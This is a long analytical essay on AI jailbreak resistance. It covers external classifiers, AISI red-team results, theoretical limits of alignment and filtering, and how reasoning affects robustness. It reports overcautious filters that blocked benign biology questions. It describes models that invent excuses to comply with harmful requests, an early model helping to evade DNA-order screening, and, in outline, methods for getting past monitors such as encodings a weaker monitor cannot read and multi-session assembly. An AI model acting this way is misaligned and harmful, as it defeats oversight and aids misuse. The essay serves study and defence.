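OpenAI's figures also suggest that it was relying more on safeguards outside the model than before. On a test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time without the monitors, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. It was also much more willing to answer harmless questions about advanced biology. A developer that trusts its external safeguards can make the model itself less cautious. For Astra two months later, OpenAI again put more effort into the model itself, and the refusal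 rate on its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks rose from Sol's 59% to 91.5%.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known outside evidence for this view is the comparison Davies described, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading systems from 2024 and 2025. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks for requests about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes because the expert could find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required inventing a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

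AISI links progress of this kind to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, deliberative alignment, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these measures. It is still evidence that developers can make a difference, since an attacker who could previously copy a jailbreak now had to create one.

The 40-fold difference comes from two systems and one subject, which is too little to establish a trend. The subject, biological misuse, is one that AISI describes as among the most heavily defended, and protection was much weaker for some other systems and subjects. Expert hours are a rough measure because they depend on who the expert is and what has already leaked. AISI also measured whether the systems complied, and compliance does not establish that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

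Whether seven hours makes a jailbreak "very expensive" depends on the attacker. About one working day of effort would deter a bored teenager and perhaps many petty criminals, but it would be a trivial obstacle for a government weapons program. The developers' case that their safeguards protect against serious attackers rests more on monitoring and bans, which the time to a first jailbreak largely doesn't measure.

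### What the filters miss and whom they block

Critics object that filters cover only the subjects their developers chose and that they hinder legitimate users. The first objection is true. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to guard against weapons that could cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's two-tier monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities that these leave out. AISI has often found it much easier to jailbreak the same system on subjects other than biological misuse.

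Developers reply that they concentrate on subjects where misuse could be catastrophic. That priority is sensible, but it means a low success rate for jailbreaks about nerve agents is weak evidence of how often jailbreaks for fraud or harassment succeed. Some subjects are also harder to filter. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block when the same knowledge has few harmless uses. Security professionals routinely look for software flaws, so a filter that blocked all such work would also stop the people who fix them.

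The burden on legitimate users has varied a great deal. Even when the average refusal rate is only 0.05%, the refusals fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues had already found that their classifiers wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than others.

Fable 5 made the problem much more visible. At launch, its deliberately cautious classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions never fell back to a weaker model, which means up to 5% did. This is not directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests, but it is clearly a heavier burden. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive and potentially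 frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them.

Anthropic answered that it would otherwise have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, and that sending a blocked request to a weaker model is better than refusing it. It then rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, should now trigger far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

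Better filters don't necessarily reduce the burden on ordinary users, because each more capable model gives developers a new reason for caution. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and acknowledges that they cause friction for ordinary users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which has stronger cybersecurity skills. The model's filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Anthropic's less capable Opus 5.

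Both companies are turning to verified access, which gives approved researchers and security teams more freedom than the public. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. The extra freedom makes an approved account more valuable to a thief, and OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity program to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable models.

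## The view that jailbreaks will keep working

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. People who expect jailbreaks to keep working take this as a sign that extra layers of safeguards affect how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but not whether one exists. Some of their other reasons for expecting the pattern to continue are mathematical.

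### The record through 2026

AISI's jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It is unclear how many systems AISI tried to jailbreak. It had studied more than 30 by then, but much of its work measures what models can do, so it probably attacked the safeguards of fewer.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence about ordinary attackers than it seems. AISI's testers are specialists who work with the developers, and the developers presumably don't ban their accounts. Such a team will usually find a jailbreak if it keeps looking, so how long each one took to find is more informative than the fact that it was found.

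The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the updates stopped the jailbreak.

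In July, AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, as OpenAI acknowledged. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, without appearing to reduce its skill.

AISI had help that a criminal would lack. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the chain of thought of the model that judges conversations, and learned immediately how the classifiers labeled each attempt. That must have shortened the work, though by an unknown amount.

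OpenAI said it had fixed everything its private testers found, but said only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" AISI's jailbreaks. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. In August, AI Frontiers reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that some gaps remained.

The record becomes harder to follow with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The safeguards section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes no jailbreak test by AISI. Four private companies attacked the model, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria required a jailbreak to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies block and leave the model able to do the work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI checked this with ExploitBench, a set of tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks. A prompt that drew out a few prohibited answers would not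 necessarily count. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

There is even less evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well both models could break into a test version of a company network. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results are not evidence about jailbreaks. Gray Swan's figure for chemical misuse indicates that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards can fail, but it does not show that any one method defeats them across a whole subject.

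Judging by the public evidence, AISI's record held through GPT-5.6, but it is unclear whether it held for OpenAI's two later flagship models. Anthropic's Fable 5 may be an exception, since Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of it. The looser claim that someone soon breaks each new leading model in some way has held up better.

### Why one gap is enough

People can word the same dangerous request in endless ways. A developer has to anticipate all of them but can train and test on only a tiny fraction, and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

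AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in subjects where they refused others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one in six. Many of those answers may have been mild, since SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that the answers that got through varied a lot in risk.

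OpenAI's own tests of Astra fit the argument well. When OpenAI replayed previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks, none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed, but a search for new techniques found some that worked. OpenAI's repairs had evidently covered variations as well as the known attacks, which is more than a simple patch would do, but they left other gaps.

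Such gaps matter because the useful knowledge is still in the model. Under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a software flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a setting OpenAI offers to approved defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI wants defenders to have this ability, so it can't remove it from the model and has to withhold it from other users instead. A jailbreak is a way for those users to get around that restriction.

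Developers could avoid this problem by never teaching a model the dangerous material. AISI reported early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of training can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, though it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice. This approach seems more promising for a few specialized facts about pathogens than for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A capable model might also work out some of the missing material from what it did learn.

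But the attacker doesn't always have the easier job. If an attack takes hundreds of steps, the developer may need to detect it only once to close the account.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known proof that training can't rule out jailbreaks comes from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treated a model's output as a mixture of two sources:

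P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a source of text that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight on the bad source. Safety training makes α small. Each sentence of a prompt then acts as evidence about which source is producing the text. A sentence more typical of the bad source shifts weight toward it, as in Bayes' theorem.

Let β be the average strength of this evidence per sentence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sources give the sentence. After n such sentences, the odds on the bad source have grown by a factor of about e^(βn), so they become even when n is roughly ln(1/α)/β. By lengthening the prompt further, the attacker can bring the model's behavior as close to that of the bad source as they like.

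Under this argument, safety training helps little, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Suppose, for example, that β = 0.1. If the bad source's weight, α, is one in a million, the attacker needs about 138 sentences. If more training cuts α to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 276. Wolf and colleagues also proved that a long enough prompt can overcome a protective instruction placed before the user's text. To block the argument, training would have to remove the bad behavior altogether, so that α = 0.

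The proof makes strong assumptions: the model acts like a fixed mixture of two sources, the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, and the two remain distinguishable sentence after sentence. Real models may not work this way. If a model became more likely to refuse as a conversation turned hostile, the same sentences would lead to refusal instead. The assumption that α is above zero is easier to accept, since language models give some probability, however tiny, to almost any text.

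Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone can find it easily. The proof builds the prompt from text typical of the bad source, and an attacker who could get such text freely would hardly need a jailbreak. Real attackers have to search for a prompt, and the theorem doesn't limit how much effort that takes. It limits only the prompt's length, and that limit depends on α and β, whose values are unknown for commercial models. If β were 0.00001 in the example above, the 138 sentences would become about 1.4 million, probably far more than a model could read at once.

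The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks the answer or a monitor that bans the account. The proof defines "bad behavior" as whatever a scoring function rates as bad, so a model could exhibit it without correctly answering a hard chemistry question.

Filters have theoretical limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that if certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A given commercial model may not be one of them. The filter fails because it has less computing power than the model it protects, so the model can interpret text that the filter can't. AISI describes a practical version, in which an attacker and a model converse in a language or encoding that a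 weaker monitoring model can't interpret. Classifiers that read the model's activations may narrow this gap, since they draw on the model's own interpretation of the text.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a knowledgeable person can assemble forbidden material from answers that are each permissible. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps across several sessions, accounts or tools. A filter that judges one exchange at a time would miss this, though monitoring an account over weeks might catch it. The person has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger from novices.

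### What the developers concede

Developers largely accept that they can't make a model unbreakable. Anthropic said in June 2026 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider at present. The admission is credible because it is awkward for a company that sells its models partly on safety. But Anthropic made it while defending Fable 5's safeguards, when it helped to point out that no competitor's were perfect either. By saying "at present", Anthropic also limited its claim to current methods and left open whether someone will find a better one.

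OpenAI wrote in July that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. In September it repeated this about "any deep learning based model", which includes every leading chatbot. In both documents, it called jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". These statements don't establish how much effort a jailbreak takes, and OpenAI says it aims to make universal ones take considerable time and effort to find.

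### Breakable at a price

Even if every system can be broken, breaking one may take more resources than most attackers have. Bank safes, for example, have never been unbreakable, but few bank robbers break into them. To answer this objection, people who expect jailbreaks to keep working have to show that jailbreaking takes few resources, or that it will take fewer over time.

Published evidence on the effort a jailbreak takes is mixed. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of Astra took about 200,000 GPU hours, or nearly 23 years on a single GPU. That figure counts only the target model's computation, not the attacking models'. OpenAI's attackers could also see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't, so an outsider running the same search would presumably need more GPU time. Yet human experts at AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 within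 hours, with somewhat similar inside information. Skill seems to matter more than computing power, and few people have that much skill.

AISI's published times also don't clearly show that jailbreaks have kept taking longer to find since 2025. AISI needed more than seven hours to jailbreak a 2025 system for biological misuse, six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity, and often only "hours" to jailbreak GPT-5.6. These figures can't establish that safeguards stopped improving, because the subjects differed and AISI's access probably did too.

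Automation could make jailbreaks easier to develop. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, by AISI researchers, reported in February 2026 the first fully automated attack to develop universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI says its automated attackers now do more with the same amount of computing power. For now that mostly helps OpenAI find weaknesses before release, but criminals may eventually have equally good tools.

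Jailbreaks are also becoming more valuable, which the reply tends to overlook. In July, OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. Such people might give up after a day of failed attempts. Two months later, in a supervised test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and turned them into a working attack on its official release, which took 41 hours in all. A jailbreak that unlocked that ability would be worth a great deal to a criminal gang or a government, and either could hire experts to work on one for months. OpenAI's threat model for Astra accordingly covers well-resourced attackers as well as small groups. The level of difficulty that kept most attackers away from GPT-5.6 may therefore be too low for Astra.

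## Whether longer thinking or greater capability makes a model harder to coerce

A new model is usually more capable than the last one and often thinks for longer before it answers. Its developer has also had more time to work on safety training and filters. If the new model is harder to jailbreak, any of these changes could be the reason. The comparison between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did not separate them.

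Developers also have more reason to protect a model as it becomes more dangerous. OpenAI, for example, used its activation classifiers only on the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Capability and resistance would therefore tend to rise together even if intelligence itself didn't make a model refuse. To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers have to compare models that differ in one respect and are otherwise as similar as possible.

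### Capability across different models

AISI's main evidence on capability comes from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated settings. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools to do things like look up medical records or buy things. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke every rule that the attackers targeted. The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models.

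AISI compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Davies described the trend as positive but undramatic, and very different from the 40-fold increase in the time AISI needed to jailbreak a leading system.

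With so few models, this low R² is easy to over-interpret. If AISI's comparison covers all 19, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. That range includes no relationship, but also one in which capability accounts for 45% of the variation. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the models come from the same developer and probably share weaknesses.

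R² also doesn't show what caused the differences. If a company with very capable models had neglected safety training, its poor results could hide a real benefit of capability. The trend would exaggerate that benefit if the most capable models came from the companies that worked hardest on safety.

The competition also covered more than jailbreaking. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. The user may want nothing harmful, so recognizing the user's intent does little to help the model resist. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Only one of the four kinds of target, prohibited content such as malicious code or scams, closely resembles what a jailbreaker wants. Davies also called GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

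Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a second competition, with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, also showed a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. All the attempts were indirect prompt injections, so the results provide even less evidence about jailbreaks than those of the first competition.

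Comparing closely related models avoids some of these problems. In the 2025 competition, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more robust. The smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Part of that difference may be because o4-mini was not in the original competition and none of the attacks had been developed against it.

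FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 are more informative about jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 500 expert-designed jailbreaks on both models. Ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A general gain in intelligence should have helped in every subject, so an improvement only in biology looks much more like targeted work by the developer.

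AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. It works closely with the companies and is well placed to judge, but it doesn't publish a measure of effort. Without one, the argument can easily become circular, with a company's effort inferred from how well its model held up. AISI has better evidence from within a single system, where safeguards against biological misuse differ in strength from those for other subjects even though the model is equally intelligent in both cases.

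### Reasoning models and similar models without reasoning

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested three pairs of open-weight models, each matching a reasoning model with a similar one that answered directly. They used 35 tests in seven categories and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied. The average attack success rate was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others, but the two groups differed much more within individual categories.

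| Kind of attack | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial text added to the end of a request | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes for computer terminals | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Instructions meant to override earlier ones | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Requests for malicious web-page code | 33.1% | 4.4% |

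The reasoning models did much better when a request was plainly malicious and worse when the attack was more elaborate. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may try to interpret everything in a prompt, including odd text that a simpler model ignores. Similarly, in 2023, GPT-4 complied with encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read.

The three-point difference in the averages means very little. Role-play accounts for 17 of the 35 tests, while the automated search and the added text account for one each. If all seven categories had equal weight, the reasoning models would do slightly worse, with attacks succeeding about 45.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for their counterparts. Results also differed sharply between pairs. The automated search succeeded 81.5% of the time on DeepSeek's reasoning model and 3.7% on its counterpart, but in the Llama pair it succeeded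 less often on the reasoning model, at 25.9% compared with 48.1%.

The pairs also differ in more than reasoning. Krishna and colleagues compared Qwen's reasoning model with one specialized for coding. The Llama reasoning model is a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, while its counterpart is a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Differences in training data or safety work could explain much of what the researchers found.

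A larger comparison by Huawei researchers more clearly favored reasoning. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and concluded that reasoning and training mattered more than size. The three safest were all reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked as safer than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about six times as large.

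But the same study found that learning to reason can make a model less safe. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training existing models on the outputs of its much larger R1, and these were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek had started from. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model, ranked among the five safest. The ranking also covers attacks that require more control over a model than a chatbot's users have, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model resists prompting.

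### The same model with more or less thinking

Testing one model at several levels of thinking, as Zaremba and colleagues did with o1, avoids differences in training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports an especially large effect in GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers scattered the parts of a harmful objective through a long text, so the model had to put them together to see what the request was for. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

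This result fits Alexander Wei's argument that a reasoning model can work out what a request means before judging it. At low effort, the model did worst when finding the objective took several steps of deduction, and extra thinking helped more in harder cases. But the returns diminished: reasoning at high effort was more than twice as long as at medium, and a fifth of the responses were still unsafe.

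Extra thinking helped other models less. In the 2025 competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. In tests a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 models less safe and Gemini 3 models safer.

Timm and colleagues state that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to detect an adversarial prompt and a separate monitor has more reasoning to inspect. They made this claim to justify their test settings and did not measure the effect.

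FAR.AI's results show that a high reasoning setting is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. The two models it jailbroke cheaply, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran at the highest reasoning level available, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks even though they ran at medium in the first round of testing. One company's "medium" may involve more thinking than another's "high", and FAR.AI tested the models together with their outside filters. Still, the difference between these products is far too large to attribute to the reasoning setting.

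The least encouraging evidence comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, in which three Princeton researchers gave four open-weight models thousands of harmful and harmless requests with thinking switched on and off. They sampled 32 answers to each request in each setting. For 70% to 97% of the requests, thinking did not change whether the model usually refused or complied. When thinking did change this, it mostly made three of the models more likely to comply and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Refusing more requests of every kind makes a model harder to misuse without making it better at recognizing misuse.

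The Princeton researchers could also predict most outcomes before a model had done any visible thinking. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy at predicting whether the model would refuse or comply was 76% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the thinking was useless, because some requests are so obvious that a model needs no time to judge them.

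They therefore also cut each chain of thought short and had the model answer repeatedly from that point. After a fifth of the thinking, the answers already tended to agree on whether to refuse. Some chains of thought swung from arguments for refusing to arguments for complying, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of those swings had no significant effect on the answer. The rest almost always moved the answer in the same direction as the arguments, so these models can evidently deliberate about safety, although they rarely do.

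The four models are fairly small, with about 20 billion parameters at most, so larger ones may deliberate more. The Princeton results are also compatible with the large gain in GPT-OSS-120B. A model that has to piece together a request from a long document probably benefits more from extra thinking than one that reads it in a single sentence.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

Reasoning can make a model less safe even when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied open-weight models that were further trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. They asked the models 313 harmful questions without disguising them. The share of harmful answers rose from under 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it. The threshold for harm was fairly low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same before and after.

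In many cases the model invented an excuse for the user. One model was asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. It wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, which nothing in the request suggested, and then produced the plan. Other chains of thought treated a question as hypothetical or as research for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

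The models could still recognize harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the questions as safe or unsafe, they got at least 95% right. The models had not copied their excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 examples used to train one of the models, s1.1, for the usual phrases and found none.

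To test whether the excuses made a difference, Yong and Bach identified patterns in s1.1's activations that corresponded to compliance and to perceived harm. They then paused the model at an excuse and made it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. On their scale, the original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either measure. The model also refused more often when they restored the perceived-harm pattern after an excuse.

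Self-jailbreaking accounted for between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, so the excuses explain only some of the failures. In s1.1, the activations already strongly indicated compliance at the end of the user's prompt, before the model began its chain of thought. Training in mathematics and science had apparently made the model more compliant in general, and the model then justified complying in its reasoning. This would also help explain why the Princeton researchers could predict so many outcomes at the first token.

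Attackers can also exploit a model's long reasoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025) reported that researchers from Oxford, Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere had jailbroken several leading models this way, with very high success rates.

Self-jailbreaking was easy to correct. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the model it was based on, using the same science examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies. The new version refused more than 95% of the harmful requests on two benchmarks and performed as well as before on mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, it still produced excuses in its chain of thought before refusing. The model was small and the requests were mostly blunt, so 50 examples would probably do much less against a skilled attacker.

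### Why the effect of reasoning depends on training

Reasoning does not seem to make a model resistant by itself, since training a model to reason made it much more compliant and 50 examples were enough to reverse the effect. The results for GPT-OSS also suggest that training determines whether reasoning makes a model more or less resistant. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the Princeton tests that became more inclined to refuse when it reasoned, and GPT-OSS-120B became much more resistant with extra reasoning effort. Both models come from OpenAI, which developed deliberative alignment, so they may have learned to consider a safety policy while reasoning.

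*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that this pattern arises because extra thinking helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the model's training data. A model that has learned to follow safety rules on similar material can use the extra time to apply them to a new combination. To test this, the researchers weakened their attacks on less robust models, which brought the inputs closer to those models' training data. Extra thinking then began to help these models too. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning will help least against unfamiliar attacks, which capable attackers try to invent.

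FAR.AI's tests also show that recognizing a request as harmful may do little to stop a model from answering it. Timm and colleagues asked each of four leading models to classify 360 dangerous requests, and counted a blocked or refused attempt at classification as a "harmful" rating. Grok 4.5 rated 359 of them harmful, and the other three models rated all 360 harmful. Yet Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the requests in at least one subject when a jailbreak was added. They had classified the requests without jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks may have worked partly by hiding the harm. But even at its highest reasoning setting, neither model reliably recognized the harm and refused.

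Longer thinking makes some models harder to coerce, since o1 and GPT-OSS-120B resisted more when they thought longer and their training stayed the same. In other models it has no effect or makes them easier to coerce, so its benefit seems to depend on safety training that teaches the model how to use it. There is weaker evidence that general capability alone makes models harder to coerce, although 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. OpenAI's own tests are consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its less capable predecessors, while GPT-6 Astra did much better, which OpenAI attributes to new safety training. However, most of the controlled comparisons used models much less capable than today's best, and longer thinking may help more in models that are much better at reasoning.

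## Whether the gains hold against attackers the model has not met

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's progress to new safety training. Astra may have become better at refusing prohibited requests in any form, or it may mainly have learned to recognize attacks that OpenAI already knew about. A test made of old attacks wouldn't show which, because Astra would pass it either way.

### OpenAI's models with the filters off

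In OpenAI's tests without outside filters, GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly improve on GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra, released two months later, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

When OpenAI announced these two figures, it did not explain how it had chosen the requests or confirm that the filters were off. The system card that followed two days later describes a similar test with the filters off. That test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacking models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. As OpenAI acknowledges, those earlier models were therefore bound to score lower.

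An extreme case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 100 work on each of two models, but only 10 work on both. If a tester runs only the 100 prompts that broke the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%. Safety training will seem to have worked very well, although the second model is no more robust than the first. Real models from one company probably share more weaknesses than this, which makes the bias smaller, but it still favors the newer model. If OpenAI chose its cybersecurity prompts in the same way, the gap between Sol and Astra probably overstates the improvement.

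A developer can also bias a test by removing prompts. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, it dropped the StrongREJECT examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, already handled safely. This keeps the test difficult, but the test won't detect a later model getting worse on the dropped examples. On the remaining examples, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor, but the faster GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed the decline partly to grading errors and partly to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help.

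Half the prompts in each of OpenAI's static tests of Astra came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If Astra had only memorized its training attacks, it should have done badly on that half, but OpenAI describes its overall scores as high. This is good evidence against pure memorization, but it doesn't remove the selection problem. The held-out attacker was also trying to break earlier GPT models, so its prompts still put those models at a disadvantage.

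OpenAI's multi-turn test handles selection better. Because the attacker adapts to the replies, each model faces attacks suited to its own weaknesses. OpenAI held these attackers out of training too, and says they were quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra still did better than earlier models. This is the best public evidence that an OpenAI model's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so OpenAI may have overlooked the same kinds of attack in both training and testing. It may also have developed the attackers' strategies on older models, which would reintroduce some of the selection.

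OpenAI's results on prompt injection show how much the choice of attacker can matter. OpenAI trains its models to resist planted instructions using an automated attacker, GPT-Red. In an evaluation that also used GPT-Red, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making successful attacks about 18 times rarer. Gray Swan separately tested 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in the year. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold drop.

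These two results use different units, but a large gap remains after converting them. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold improvement. Astra also had its safeguards switched on in Gray Swan's test, which should have helped it. So Astra did improve against outsiders' attacks, but by much less than against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but jailbreak training probably shows some of the same pattern. OpenAI's tests of Astra support this, since a search for new jailbreaks found some that worked after every replayed one had failed.

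### GPT-6.2 Astra loses some ground

The next release showed that a developer can also lose this kind of progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the models' system card, OpenAI observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thought the change only partly solved the problem. Making a model refuse more requests protects against misuse, but it doesn't necessarily make the refusals harder to get around.

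An outside test by SecureBio found a larger lapse in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI did not release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent has to evade the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With the external biology filters off, the early version refused 2.1% of requests, whereas previous pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This lowers the direct risk, but SecureBio noted that the same help might work for dangerous sequences too.

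The model gave these answers without a jailbreak because it no longer refused a kind of request that its predecessor always refused. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and on November 6 received an updated model, which refused every request in the benchmark with the filters still off.

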